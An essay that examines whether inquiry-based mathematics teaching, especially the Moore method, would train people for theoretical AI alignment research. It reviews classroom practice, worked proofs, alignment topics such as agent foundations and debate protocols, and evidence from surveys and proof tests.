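# Inquiry-based learning as training for mathematical AI alignment research

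## The teaching method and the research it would prepare people for

Inquiry-based learning (IBL) is a way of teaching mathematics in which students work through a planned sequence of problems or theorems, present their solutions in class and criticise one another's. Its oldest and strictest form is the Moore method, which the American topologist R. L. Moore began using at the University of Pennsylvania in 1911 and later made famous at the University of Texas. Moore's students proved the theorems themselves, rather than watching the professor prove them at the board and then doing exercises on them, as in an ordinary lecture course.

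AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Theoretical alignment uses mathematics to define, and then prove, properties that would make AI systems safe or faithful to human intentions. The work needs people who can prove new results and keep going when nobody can tell them what to try next. Supporters of the Moore method say it produces such people.

### How a Moore-method class runs

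At the first meeting, Moore defined the basic terms, usually stated one to three theorems, and sent everyone home. In an account that MacTutor reprinted as *Paul Halmos describes the Moore method*, the mathematician Paul Halmos says that when the students returned, Moore called on one by name to prove Theorem 1, then on another. If nobody had a proof, he went on to Theorem 2. He dismissed the class if nobody could prove any of the theorems, and students soon realized he was serious.

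F. Burton Jones, one of Moore's students, says that students had to find proofs at home and construct examples showing that the theorem would fail if one weakened or dropped a hypothesis. Coppin, Mahavier and colleagues (2009) quote his account at length in *In the Classroom*.

A student with a proof presented it at the blackboard while the others looked for mistakes. According to Halmos, anyone who saw an error had to point it out and, if possible, correct it. A presenter who could not repair the flaw sat down, and Moore either called on someone else or left the theorem for another day. Once he knew the class, he called on the weakest student first. This kept the course from becoming a series of lectures by the best student, and Halmos thought it also made the class fiercely competitive, since nobody wanted to remain the weakest. Jones, who studied under Moore, instead remembered "a serious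 community effort to understand the argument". Halmos did not study under Moore, which may account for some of the difference.

The hardest part of the teacher's job is deciding how much to help. In a survey of research on teaching proof, the Mathematical Association of America lists what an instructor can do when nobody has a proof: set a simpler proposition, postpone the theorem, or leave it unproved. The instructor may also give a hint, but only the smallest one that lets the students finish the proof themselves. Moore's summary, which the University of Texas at Austin quotes from a biography by John Parker, was "That student is taught the best who is told the least." Teaching this way takes more preparation than one might expect, because nobody can judge the smallest useful hint without knowing where a particular student is stuck. The teachers in Coppin and colleagues' collection therefore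 keep some form of diary on each student.

### One theorem at the blackboard

The MAA survey reproduces a student's argument that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 for every odd integer n. The student notes that 1² − 1 = 0, 3² − 1 = 8 and 5² − 1 = 24 are all divisible by 8, writes "and so on", and concludes that the statement holds for all odd n. Variations of this answer are surprisingly common. The habit behind it is reasonable in other fields, since social scientists draw general conclusions from many cases all the time.

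Suppose a student puts this answer on the board in a Moore-method class. The arithmetic is correct. A classmate could ask about 7, but the reply that 7² − 1 = 48 = 6 × 8 would only add another example, not prove the claim for every odd number. A better objection is to apply the same reasoning to a false claim: 3 is prime, 5 is prime, 7 is prime, and so on, therefore every odd number above 1 is prime. Since 9 is not prime, this kind of reasoning is unreliable, and the presenter needs an argument that covers every odd number at once.

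Say the student comes back at the next meeting having started from the definition. An odd number is one more than an even number, so n = 2k + 1 for some integer k, and

n² − 1 = (2k + 1)² − 1 = 4k² + 4k = 4k(k + 1).

This shows that 4 divides n² − 1. If the student now writes "so 8 divides it", a classmate should ask where the other factor of 2 comes from. The teacher should wait. If the whole class stays stuck, the teacher can ask "What do you know about k and k + 1?" but should give little more help than that. They are consecutive integers, so one of them is even. Hence k(k + 1) = 2m for some integer m, and n² − 1 = 8m, which completes the proof.

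Jones's other assignment, testing the hypotheses, also works here. Without the word "odd", the statement fails at n = 2, where n² − 1 = 3. With 16 in place of 8, it fails at n = 3. A student who tries more values may notice that 5, 7 and 11 give 24, 48 and 120, all multiples of 24, while 3 and 9 give 8 and 80, which are not. The student may then guess, correctly, that n² − 1 is a multiple of 24 whenever n is odd and not a multiple of 3, a result that was not on the sheet.

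*Proof skill* consists of three abilities: constructing proofs, judging whether an argument is valid, and understanding proofs one reads. Knowing the material doesn't guarantee any of them. The MAA survey describes two studies in which Keith Weber watched eight undergraduates who had completed abstract algebra try to prove statements about groups. In the cases where a student knew the necessary facts and could write the proof once told which ones to use, the students failed to find the proof unprompted 68% of the time. According to UT Austin's *History of IBL at UT*, a committee there made a similar distinction in the late 1990s, when it listed proving theorems and deciding whether a given proof is correct as separate things its students could not do well enough.

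Moore-method students practise constructing proofs at home and judging their classmates' proofs in class. They get less practice at understanding proofs. They must follow a classmate's argument at the board, but under the strict rules they have no finished mathematical text to learn to read.

### How the variants differ

Moore barred books on the subject, discussion between classmates and all but the briefest lectures. Parker's biography mentions exceptions to the ban on books. Textbooks were a source of problems in calculus and analytic geometry, and some doctoral students consulted the literature, mainly to make sure that their theses were original. Moore said in a 1966 film that he didn't want "any teamwork," because a theorem that came out of a discussion would belong to nobody in particular.

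Teachers who use a modified Moore method relax different parts of this. *Inquiry-Based Learning* (McLoughlin, 2009) describes one version in detail. McLoughlin lets students read books for definitions and exposition, and asks them to uncover a model proof one line at a time, trying to supply each line before they see it. Moore had taught himself calculus this way. Students may not work together before a presentation or on anything graded, but they may discuss an argument afterwards. McLoughlin lectures briefly on definitions, occasionally on a sample argument, and again after a presentation that has left people confused. William S. Mahavier, who took his doctorate under Moore, was more relaxed about lecturing. In remarks that UT Austin reproduces, Mahavier considers the amount of lecturing unimportant as long as the teacher interacts regularly with the students and gives them challenging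 problems.

Most people now use the term IBL more broadly still. *I on the Prize* (Laursen and Rasmussen, 2019) traces how the movement that Moore's former students started grew into what its members call a "big tent". This includes small-group work as well as presentations at the board, and short lectures to close a topic or lead into the next.

Inquiry-oriented instruction has a separate history in education research. Students begin with informal tasks, and the teacher guides them to reinvent the formal definitions and theorems. An abstract algebra curriculum described in a grant record on Grantome alternates between phases in which students develop a concept from intuition and prior knowledge and phases in which they prove results from the formal definition.

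| | Strict Moore method | Modified Moore method | IBL as now commonly taught | Inquiry-oriented instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | None on the subject | Some, often with guidance | Varies by teacher | Varies; class work starts from designed tasks |
| Collaboration | None | Little, or only after a presentation | Common, often in small groups | Central |
| Lecturing | Almost none | Short, on definitions or after confusion | Short lectures to open or close a topic | Teacher links students' ideas to the standard mathematics |
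| Who supplies the definitions | Teacher | Teacher or book | Usually the teacher's problem sequence | Students, with guidance |

A class described as IBL may still be taught mostly by lecture. Vishnubhotla and colleagues surveyed American teachers of first-semester calculus in 2019, and Bressoud summarises the results in *The State of IBL*. Of the 289 who said they were using IBL, 127 (44%) spent on average more than 60% of class time lecturing. In a 50-minute class, their students got almost 8 minutes of small-group work, compared with just under 5 in the classes of teachers who had never heard of IBL. A study that relies on teachers' own reports to compare IBL with lectures may therefore include mostly lecture-based classes in its IBL group.

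### What theoretical alignment research asks of a person

The bottom row of the table matters most for alignment, because in much of this research the definitions are what is missing.

This is clearest in agent foundations, the attempt to define mathematically what an agent is. The *Agent Foundations* page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work appears, describes agents as "minds that try to make stuff that they want happen", which requires a definition of wanting. Suppose we say that a system wants whatever its behaviour maximises. Then even a stone wants to lie still, because we can always write down a function that scores highest on exactly what the stone does, so the definition excludes nothing. The Moonshot Alignment Program's *Theoretical Agent Foundations* track, a training course, asks participants to find better definitions of "wanting", "agency", "learning" and "preference".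 Axioms and theorems need not reflect anything in reality to be valid mathematics, as the essay *Agent foundations* observes, but a definition of wanting is useful to alignment only if it fits the AI systems people worry about.

The learning-theoretic agenda, led by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, has got further with its definitions. Its aim is a mathematical theory of agents with limited computing power. One obstacle is that proofs about learning often assume realizability, meaning that the true description of the environment is among the hypotheses the learner considers. This assumption looks doubtful when the environment contains other agents as complicated as the learner. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe two players who each try to learn the other's strategy from a class H. The strategy that learns well against everything in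 H may not itself belong to H, in which case the opponent faces a strategy it never considered. The grain of truth problem, still open in October 2026, is whether any general and natural class contains its own learner. Part of the difficulty is deciding what should count as "general and natural".

The main subject of the same paper is a case where somebody has settled the definitions. In a bandit problem a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, sees an outcome and collects a reward. In the *robust* version each hypothesis narrows the outcomes of an option down to a set of probability distributions, and an adversary picks any distribution from the set. Say option A pays 1 with a probability somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9, and option B pays 1 with probability exactly 0.5. The guaranteed value of A is 0.4 and that of B is 0.5, so the best guarantee, V\*, is 0.5. Over T rounds the learner's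 regret is

R_T = T·V\* − (expected total reward).

A learner who plays A for 100 rounds against the harshest adversary expects a total reward of 40 when the guarantee was 50, so its regret is 10. Kosoy and Pathak prove that when rewards and constraints are linear and meet some geometric conditions, a polynomial-time algorithm keeps regret to roughly √T over T rounds. No learner can improve on that by more than logarithmic factors. They also prove that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so they have no efficient algorithm unless P = NP.

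A teacher using the Moore method could give a strong class the definition of R_T and the theorem, and have them prove it on their own. But someone first had to decide that the learner should be measured against V\*. The usual benchmark is the best strategy in some class, with no assumptions about the environment, and it leads to impossibility results in many relevant settings. Kosoy's earlier work replaced that benchmark, and the theorem depends on that choice.

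Work on AI debate, in which two AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct and a human judges, shows how a definition can become inadequate. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) study a protocol in which one debater, Alice, breaks a claim into sub-claims and the other, Bob, picks one to challenge. Suppose the claim holds if a majority of published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half the papers support it, so Alice has misreported at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all the papers. If Bob picks at random among the papers she listed as supportive, he finds a falsely listed one with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. But if Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 are supportive, a single false entry could overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol therefore lets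 Bob win by showing that her argument is too fragile.

The general measure of fragility is fractional block sensitivity, ρ, which equals 4 in the two-thirds example. Bob's chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρ at each level of argument, so a debate d levels deep takes on the order of ρᵈ repetitions, up to a logarithmic factor. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, something one can put questions to but knows nothing else about. All earlier theory of debate had treated it that way. Further theorems therefore depend on someone first proposing a model of human judgement with more structure.

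The debate result also depended on reading. Fractional block sensitivity comes from query complexity, an established area of theoretical computer science, and the advance was recognizing that a stability condition from earlier work on debate was the same quantity. A student who followed Moore's rule against consulting books would have had to invent fractional block sensitivity independently.

Other recent papers also start from a new definition. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) defines what it means for a class of reward functions to be "alignment learnable" and proves that a class has this property exactly when a certain dimension of it is finite. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) extends a standard model of learning so that the learner sees several imperfect proxies for the intended goal. With this definition, one can ask how many proxies a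 learner must see to do well on the rest. In its *Learning Theory* agenda, the UK's AI Security Institute asks whether one can define a measurable statistic that would reveal a concealed goal. The institute knows of no earlier work on this question.

Finding a definition is a different task from proving a given statement, and people who recruit for this research treat the two as separate skills. MATS's *Agent Foundations* page, written for a mentoring stream under Kosoy, lists "Proving difficult original theorems" as desired experience, and separately lists turning a vague idea into something rigorous. The two skills do help each other. A good way to test a proposed definition is to try to prove from it the properties that the concept ought to have, and the stone fails that test in one line.

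*Research independence* is the ability to choose a question, formulate it precisely and make progress on it without being told the next step. A Moore-method student gets a lot of practice at making progress, but chooses and formulates questions only occasionally, such as when someone looking at n² − 1 wonders when it is divisible by 24. Students in an inquiry-oriented class do formulate definitions, but their teacher knows which definition they should end up with, whereas a researcher in agent foundations has nobody who knows that.

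### What would count as an answer

Does this kind of teaching build more proof skill and research independence than the alternatives in the same amount of time? The alternatives include good lectures, worked examples and supervised research, not only bad lectures.

The MAA survey describes a comparison by a teacher named Marty that shows why this is hard to settle. Marty taught an introductory proof course in which students practised one proof technique at a time on basic problems and presented their work at the board, but he did not use the Moore method. Over ten years at one university, students who took Marty's version were two to three times more likely to pass the next course, real analysis, than those who had lectures, and four times as likely to go on with advanced mathematics.

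The teaching may have done that, or keener students may have signed up for Marty's class. The second explanation would be a *selection effect*, a difference in outcomes that comes from who enters a course rather than what the course does. Selection effects are a particular worry with Moore, who by Jones's account chose the members of his graduate topology class carefully and kept out anyone who had already read too much about the subject.

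The safest remedy is to assign students at random, but universities rarely do this. Most of the evidence on IBL comes from *quasi-experiments*, which compare groups that weren't randomly assigned and usually adjust statistically for measured differences such as earlier grades. The adjustment cannot correct for unmeasured differences in enthusiasm.

Studies also use different tests, so researchers often convert their results to an *effect size*, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). If one class averages 70 on a proof test and another averages 65, and the standard deviation is 10, the effect size is 0.5. An effect size does not account for study time, so if the first class spent twice as long on the material, a value of 0.5 would not show that its students had learned faster.

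## What classroom observation and student surveys show

Between 2008 and 2010, researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder studied IBL in more than 100 course sections at four research universities: Chicago, Michigan, Texas at Austin, and California at Santa Barbara. *Evaluation of the IBL Mathematics Project* (Laursen, Hassi and colleagues, 2011) gives the full results, and the journal article *Benefits for Women and Men of Inquiry-Based Learning in College Mathematics* (Laursen, Hassi and colleagues, 2014) presents the main comparisons.

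The Educational Advancement Foundation, which promotes IBL and was inspired by Moore, paid for the evaluation and had supported the IBL courses in all four departments since 2004. The evaluators state that their conclusions are their own, and they reported several findings unfavorable to IBL. But their sponsor wanted IBL to spread, and the departments it supported decided which classes to label as IBL.

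### How the evaluators compared the classes

Trained observers sat in on 42 sections for about five hours each. At the end of term, 902 students in courses for mathematics, science and engineering majors filled in a survey. The evaluators could match answers from the start and end of a course for 573 students. The evaluators also used 110 interviews with students and teachers.

The evaluators also wanted to compare exam results, and tried to get IBL and lecture instructors on the same campus to include a few common questions. Campus leaders were unwilling to approach the instructors, and the instructors worried about "teaching to the test" and doubted that the results would mean anything. Nobody ran the comparison, so the study relies heavily on what students said about their own learning.

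Students were not randomly assigned to IBL and lecture sections. Some had chosen IBL, and advisers had steered others towards it or away from it. When their courses began, IBL students had slightly more personal interest in mathematics than lecture students (4.6 against 4.2 on a seven-point scale) and slightly more confidence in their ability (5.1 against 4.8). They also liked group work more.

Laursen and colleagues dealt with this by *propensity adjustment*. They estimated how likely each student was to be in an IBL section from their academic background, earlier mathematics courses and attitudes at the start, then held this likelihood constant when comparing reported gains. In effect, they compared a keen senior in an IBL class with an equally keen senior in a lecture class. The measured differences were modest. The IBL group had 8% more seniors and expected grades about 0.2 of a letter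 grade higher. Unmeasured differences may remain, such as how long students would already stick with a hard problem, which is close to what IBL is supposed to teach.

Many lecture instructors chose not to have their students take part. The lecture students who did were largely first-year calculus students, while the IBL group included many older students. The age difference probably lowered the IBL group's reported gains relative to the lecture group's, because older students tended to report smaller gains in both kinds of class.

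### What happened in class

The observers recorded what was going on during every minute of class.

| | 31 IBL sections | 11 lecture sections |
|---|---|---|
| Time on student-centred work | 62% | 8% |
| – students presenting | 24% | 2% |
| – small groups | 24% | 3% |
| – class discussion | 12% | 3% |
| Time listening to the instructor | 27% | 87% |
| Average length of a lecture | 9 minutes | 43 minutes |
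| Questions from students, per hour | 13 | 5 |
| Students who asked a question in a given class | 33% | 14% |

(Computer work makes up the rest of the student-centred time.)

On average, these IBL classes differed from lectures, unlike many of the self-described IBL classes in Bressoud's summary. However, a few sections labelled IBL were mostly lecture, and a few lecture sections included presentations or group work.

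The IBL classes also differed greatly from Moore's. They spent as much time on small-group work, which Moore would have forbidden, as on presentations at the board. Presentations dominated at two of the universities and group work at the other two. The presentation classes were closer to Moore's and more often served upper-level students majoring in mathematics, science or engineering. In interviews, students credited their learning to working on a problem alone and then talking it over with other people. The results are therefore evidence about IBL as now commonly taught and can't show what the strict method would have done.

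Class size may explain part of the difference between the groups. IBL sections averaged 19 students and lecture sections averaged 48, but a few very large lectures raised the lecture average, and most lecture sections had between 15 and 30 students. Still, a student in a class of 20 may ask more questions and get more help, whatever the teaching method.

Across 36 sections, the evaluators found a correlation of 0.39 between student-centred time and average reported gains in mathematical thinking, so class time accounted for about 15% of the variation in gains between sections. Gains correlated more strongly, at 0.63, with observers' ratings of how far students set the pace and direction of the class. Gains seemed to level off in the sections with the most student-centred time. Laursen and colleagues call this analysis promising but incomplete, and 36 sections are too few to identify the best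 amount of student-centred time. If the levelling-off is real, though, it counts against Moore's maxim that the best-taught student is the one "told the least".

### What students said they had gained

In the end-of-course survey, students rated their gains from 1 (little or no gain) to 5 (great gain). IBL students reported larger gains on every measure. The effect sizes were 0.24 for cognitive gains, such as understanding concepts and thinking mathematically, 0.26 for affective gains, such as confidence and persistence, and 0.31 for collaborative gains.

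These differences are small. The methods appendix, *Study Methods for Student Surveys* (Assessment & Evaluation Center for Inquiry-Based Learning in Mathematics, 2011), gives standard deviations of around one point for the scales behind these measures, so an effect size of 0.24 is about a quarter of the distance between adjacent answers.

The effect sizes also come from raw averages, and only the tests of statistical significance adjusted for who enrolled. For cognitive gains, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times if IBL made no difference. But the test treated more than 500 students as independent, although classmates share a teacher and the lecture students came from fewer than 20 sections. A couple of unusually poor lecturers could therefore have affected the result more than that probability suggests.

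IBL students also reported gains more often in their written comments, where about 37% volunteered at least one, compared with 21% of lecture students.

Among students who had taken no college mathematics before, those in IBL courses reported larger cognitive, affective and social gains than those in lectures. Among students who had taken six or more courses, those in IBL reported larger affective and social gains but no clear cognitive advantage. A training programme for alignment researchers would recruit mainly from this second group. The lack of a clear cognitive advantage may partly reflect small numbers, however. Seniors and graduate students in IBL sections rated their gains in persistence at 3.5, against 2.9 in lectures, but the difference was not statistically significant. A gap half that size was highly significant among first-year students, so the lecture group must have included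 few older students.

IBL students also told interviewers that they spent many hours preparing for class, so a larger gain per course does not necessarily mean a larger gain per hour of work.

### The gender gap and the limits of self-report

In lecture sections, women reported cognitive gains 0.46 standard deviations smaller than men's and affective gains 0.40 standard deviations smaller. Neither gap appeared in IBL sections, where women reported larger collaborative gains than men. On the mathematical thinking scale, men and women both averaged 3.9 in IBL sections, while in lecture sections men averaged 3.6 and women 3.2.

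Most of the overall advantage of IBL therefore came from women. After adjusting for students' backgrounds, Laursen and colleagues found no significant advantage for men. The 2011 evaluation likewise linked the men's larger gains to their better earlier grades or higher expected grades. A broader analysis in that evaluation adjusted only for the grade students expected at the end of the course, and it found an advantage for men, though a weaker one than for women.

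Women in both kinds of course went on to earn grades as good as men's. From this, Laursen and colleagues infer that women in lecture sections learned no less than men but had a weaker sense of what they had mastered.

If women in lectures learned as much as men, then something other than learning shifted their ratings by 0.46 standard deviations, nearly twice the 0.24 by which IBL students' ratings exceeded lecture students'. The survey therefore can't rule out that the whole IBL advantage in reported cognitive gains came from courses making students feel more capable without teaching them more mathematics.

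The evidence from grades also has weaknesses. It comes from earlier students in the courses, not from those who filled in the survey. The pattern also varied by course. Among students who had taken a first-year IBL course, women later earned lower grades than both the men in their own classes and the women who had taken the lecture version. On a later test of abstract algebra, men outscored women only in the inquiry-oriented classes.

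Some of the trouble comes from the survey's design. Students rated their gains only once, at the end, so they had to remember what they could do at the start and guess how much of the change was due to the course. The scale had no option for getting worse. Ratings also clustered near the top, which the Assessment & Evaluation Center for Inquiry-Based Learning in Mathematics describes as a rather strong "halo" effect, in which a good overall impression raises the rating of each part. Students who enjoyed a class may well have given it credit for everything on the list. On the proof test the evaluators gave to a small sample, IBL and lecture students had similar overall scores.

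Self-report is better evidence about attitudes, because students know best whether they feel confident, enjoy mathematics or intend to take more of it. Asking a question before and after a course is still more informative than asking it only at the end.

### Confidence, persistence and beliefs about proof

The study asked about students' attitudes before and after the course. In lecture sections, students' confidence in their mathematical ability fell by 0.33 standard deviations, and women's fell by 0.51. Average confidence hardly changed in IBL sections, so the difference between the two groups came mainly from the loss of confidence in lectures. Losing confidence in a hard course can be realistic, but the women's larger loss seems less so, given their later grades.

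Persistence and independence matter more for research, and the evidence on them is mixed. Women rated their gains in persistence at 3.8 in IBL sections and 3.2 in lectures, while men rated theirs at 3.7 in IBL sections and 3.4 in lectures. In open-ended comments, 9% of IBL students and 3% of lecture students mentioned becoming more independent in learning or solving problems.

The before-and-after survey gives less support. It asked how often students did things like "find your own ways of thinking and understanding" when doing mathematics. Neither IBL nor lecture students as a whole changed noticeably on this scale, although first-year IBL students rose by 0.20 standard deviations. IBL students' scores for working with others rose by 0.24 standard deviations. On this evidence, the IBL courses changed how students worked together more than how they worked alone. Moore's ban on collaboration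 might produce a different balance, but data from these classes can't show whether it would.

IBL students' beliefs about proof also changed, though very little. Besides establishing that a theorem is true, a proof can explain why it is true or demonstrate a technique, as Cilli-Turner (2017) points out in *Impacts of Inquiry Pedagogy on Undergraduate Students Conceptions*. The Colorado survey contrasted the belief that proof is a tool for understanding ideas with the belief that its main purpose is to confirm what people already know. IBL students moved towards the first belief by 0.14 standard deviations. Sophomores and juniors moved towards the second.

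A later survey from Finland found partly similar results. Häsä, Westlin and Rämö (2023), in *Undergraduate students' attitudes towards mathematical proving in an introduction to proof course*, followed 267 students through a 14-week course that used a form of inquiry-based teaching with much more guidance than Moore allowed. Students began each topic by reading the course material and doing computerised exercises that gave them instant feedback. By the end of the course, they were more confident in their ability to prove things and less anxious about it.

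Häsä and colleagues cite work by Iannone and Inglis, who found that among 76 first-year students in Britain, those with more confidence in their ability to produce proofs tended to produce better ones. But the Finnish survey covered a single course and had no lecture group for comparison, so students might have gained just as much confidence from 14 weeks of good lectures on proof.

The Finnish women began with less confidence and motivation than the men, and both gaps lasted to the end of the course. The gap that vanished in Colorado was a different one, in how much students said they had gained. If women start behind and gain as much as men, they will still be behind at the end, so the two findings are largely compatible. They do differ in one respect, because women's confidence rose more than men's in the Colorado IBL sections, which should have narrowed any gap.

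The Finnish students who were most motivated at the start also did better on the final project, so a selection effect could easily be mistaken for an effect of the teaching when courses are compared.

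## What tests of proof and algebra show

The Colorado survey left open whether IBL students learn more mathematics or only rate their learning more generously. Tests can help answer this, because students who merely feel more capable after a course have no particular reason to score higher. But constructing proofs, the ability that matters most for research, is hard to learn and almost as hard to test.

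### Why proof construction is hard to test

In Keith Weber's two studies of undergraduates, the eight students failed to find a proof unprompted 68% of the time even when they knew the necessary facts, because they had no good way of choosing among what they knew. The MAA's *What is proof and what is its role in mathematics?*, a survey that describes these studies, calls the students' strategies "ineffective and crude". To prove a statement B, they would often look for any theorem of the form "A implies B" and then try to prove A, even when A was implausible.

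Weber's problems were about groups, where a group is roughly a set with an operation, such as addition, that one can always undo. Two groups are isomorphic if their elements can be paired off so that sums correspond to sums. When Weber asked whether two particular groups were isomorphic, the undergraduates first checked whether the groups were the same size, then tried and failed to construct a pairing. Doctoral students were better at choosing an approach.

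The integers and the fractions, both under addition, have the same size as infinite sets, so they would pass the undergraduates' first check. The undergraduates could then spend hours looking for a pairing that preserves addition, although none exists. A better approach is to look for a property that any such pairing would have to preserve. Every integer is a whole-number multiple of 1. If the groups were isomorphic, every fraction would likewise be a whole-number multiple of some single non-zero fraction q. But q/2 is a fraction and not a whole-number multiple of q, so the groups are not isomorphic. Someone who has finished a first course in algebra knows every fact in this proof, but the hard part is thinking to look for a preserved property.

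Eight students are too few to make 68% a reliable estimate for undergraduates in general, and Weber wasn't comparing teaching methods. But the studies show why scores on proof-writing tests are hard to interpret, since a blank answer may mean that the student could not find the proof or that they got stuck much earlier. In a study described in the MAA survey, Selden and Selden asked 61 students in introductory proof courses to translate informal statements into logical notation, and the students succeeded less than 10% of the time. Another researcher followed five undergraduates through such a course and found that they could sometimes recite a definition but not give a single example of what it defined.

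Graders also have to agree on how much a student must justify. Suppose a proof uses the fact that the derivative of x(1 + x) is 2x + 1. A calculus teacher would expect a short calculation, a teacher of real analysis might want an argument from the definition of the derivative, and a graduate lecturer would want no justification. If students in IBL and lecture classes differ in how much they usually justify, a grader may reward the habits of one class rather than the better proofs.

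Stylianides, Stylianides and Weber, in *Research on the teaching and learning of proof*, judge that there is now a good empirical basis for describing how students misunderstand proof. *Undergraduate students' mathematical proof skills* (2025), a study of 64 first-year students, treats constructing proofs and validating them as separate outcomes. It relates both to six possible causes of difficulty, including problem-solving ability, conditional reasoning and knowledge of which strategies suit which problems. A comparison of IBL with lectures could use the same outcomes, but this study did not compare ways of teaching.

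### Judging whether an argument is a proof

Testing whether students can judge a finished argument is easier, because the tester knows in advance which arguments are valid. Laursen and colleagues did this in their four-university evaluation, using items Weber had designed. Students read nine short arguments from algebra, number theory and calculus, three of them valid. They rated how well they understood each argument, how convincing they found it and how well it explained the result. They then decided whether it was a fully rigorous proof, something less, or not a proof.

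The evaluators tested 42 IBL students and 35 lecture students at the end of proof-based courses. Of the 77, 63 volunteered in return for a small fee, and most of the sample had A or B averages. Many had already taken other courses with proofs, so the test may partly have measured what they learned there.

The two groups did about equally well. On a five-point scale of conviction, IBL students rated the valid arguments 4.5 and the invalid ones 2.9 on average, while lecture students rated them 4.3 and 2.8. The results for the six invalid arguments don't consistently favour either group.

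| Invalid argument | Response | IBL | Lecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, argued from appearance | Said it was not a proof | 17% | 20% |
| Number theory, argued from examples | Said it was not a proof | 100% | 86% |
| Calculus, argued from appearance | Said it was not a proof | 55% | 43% |
| Number theory, with an invalid structure | Said it was not a proof | 67% | 66% |
| Calculus, argued deductively | Wrongly accepted it as fully rigorous | 26% | 31% |
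| Algebra, with a faulty justification | Wrongly accepted it as fully rigorous | 41% | 26% |

The only statistically significant difference was on the number theory argument from examples, which makes the same kind of mistake as the "and so on" in the proof about n² − 1. All 42 IBL students rejected it, while about five of the 35 lecture students did not. This is encouraging for a class that spends its time criticising arguments. But the evaluators compared the groups on nine arguments, and if the results were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant difference 37% of the time. Lecture students did better on the algebra argument with a faulty justification, though chance could explain that difference too. Researchers are more likely to find a faulty justification in each other's work than a proof by three examples.

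An earlier round of the test shows that such small differences are unstable. *Validation of Mathematical Proofs* (2009), the evaluators' brief on their first 24 students, reported that IBL students were less convinced by invalid arguments than non-IBL students (an average of 3.0 against 3.4). That advantage had disappeared in the full sample of 77, for which the test had nine arguments instead of ten.

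The better evidence for IBL comes from students' written reasons, which the evaluators coded for just over 50 students. Among them, 40% of lecture students made at least one false statement about an argument, compared with 14% of IBL students. IBL students were also more likely to comment repeatedly on how well an argument explained or justified its claim (48% against 20%), which Laursen and colleagues regard as closer to how mathematicians judge proofs.

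That may be right, but the same analysis found that 52% of IBL students and 51% of lecture students identified a flaw in an invalid argument at least once. The IBL students may have learned to talk critically about arguments without yet getting better at finding errors in them. The coding scheme also had 30 sub-categories, so a difference in at least one could easily have arisen by chance.

These results don't rule out an effect of IBL on judging proofs. With groups of 42 and 35, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true effect size is at least about 0.64. The differences in the Colorado survey were less than half that size, so an advantage as large as the one students reported would probably have gone undetected.

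Laursen and colleagues suggest another reason for the weak result, which is that strong students learn well under almost any teaching. They think a sample with more weak students would have shown a larger effect. Part of their evidence is a different test, given to 109 future schoolteachers before and after a two-course IBL sequence. It covered the knowledge of number and arithmetic that a teacher needs. Scores rose by 0.67 to 0.90 standard deviations, depending on the course. Students who started at or below 50% gained four or five correct answers, while those who started above 75% gained at most one.

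This only weakly supports the explanation. Some students do badly on a first test through bad luck and would do better on a second whatever happened in between, so low scorers tend to gain the most even when everyone has learned the same amount. And since every section of these courses used IBL, nobody knows how much the future teachers would have gained from lectures.

The students who took the proof test were strong, but this is less of a drawback for alignment training, because programmes in theoretical alignment would also recruit people with good grades and some experience of proof. If such students do learn equally well under most teaching methods, IBL gives them little advantage in this skill.

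One instructor also gave the proof test to an IBL class at the end of a term, then to a new class at the start of the next. Of the 20 new students, 35% accepted the argument with an invalid structure as fully rigorous, while none of the 14 who had finished the course did. However, the students who had finished found both valid and invalid arguments more convincing overall than the new students did. The two groups were different students, and there was no lecture class for comparison.

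### How students go about a proof

A 2010 literature search commissioned by the Colorado evaluators found only four empirical studies of the modified Moore method in college mathematics. The evaluators considered two of them methodologically rigorous. One was Jennifer Christian Smith's comparison of students in lecture-based and problem-based number theory courses, both of which introduced proof.

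Smith (2005), in *A Sense-making Approach to Proof*, looked at how the students approached constructing proofs, which is much closer to the skill researchers need. Students in the lecture course showed the inadequate ideas about proof that earlier research had found in typical undergraduates. Students in the problem-based course tried to make sense of the mathematics, which Smith saw in their first steps, notation, and use of examples and prior knowledge.

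The n² − 1 problem can illustrate the difference. One student might ask which technique the teacher would want, choose induction because the statement is about infinitely many numbers, and start filling in the template. Another might work out 8, 24, 48 and 80, divide each by 8 to get 1, 3, 6 and 10, and wonder why the differences between these numbers are 2, 3 and 4. The second student is using examples to find an idea for the proof, not as a substitute for a proof like the student who wrote "and so on".

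But making sense of a problem does not guarantee a proof, and the induction template would work here. Smith described the study as exploratory, and its findings are about how the students approached proofs, not how many they got right. The students could also have differed before the course, if those who liked puzzling things out preferred one built around problems.

A later survey of 61 students in both kinds of course was less favourable to problem-based teaching (Yoo and Smith, 2007, *Undergraduate Mathematics Majors' and Prospective Mathematics Teachers' Conceptions of Proof*). Views of proof improved in the problem-based sections, but not significantly more than in the lecture sections. Views about teaching did differ significantly, with students from the problem-based sections putting more weight on the process of doing mathematics. That difference could simply mean that students who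 have just taken a course organised around process come to think courses should be organised that way.

*Effects of traditional and problem-based instruction on conceptions of proof and pedagogy* (Yoo, 2008), a dissertation that Smith supervised, was more positive. It combined the survey with interviews of future teachers and concluded that problem-based courses give students more chance than lectures to develop a "humanistic" view of proof. Like Cilli-Turner's study of what students think proof is for, this is evidence about beliefs rather than ability, since a student can have an admirable view of proof and still be unable to explain why the integers and the fractions are not isomorphic.

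### Differential equations and abstract algebra

The TIMES project made larger comparisons. It trained and supported American university teachers in inquiry-oriented instruction and compared their students' test scores with those of students in other courses on the same subject.

| Average score | Inquiry-oriented classes | Comparison classes |
|---|---|---|
| Differential equations | 55.0 | 49.0 |
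| Abstract algebra, all students | 44.4 | 41.4 |
| Abstract algebra, men | 50.4 | 42.9 |
| Abstract algebra, women | 35.7 | 39.6 |

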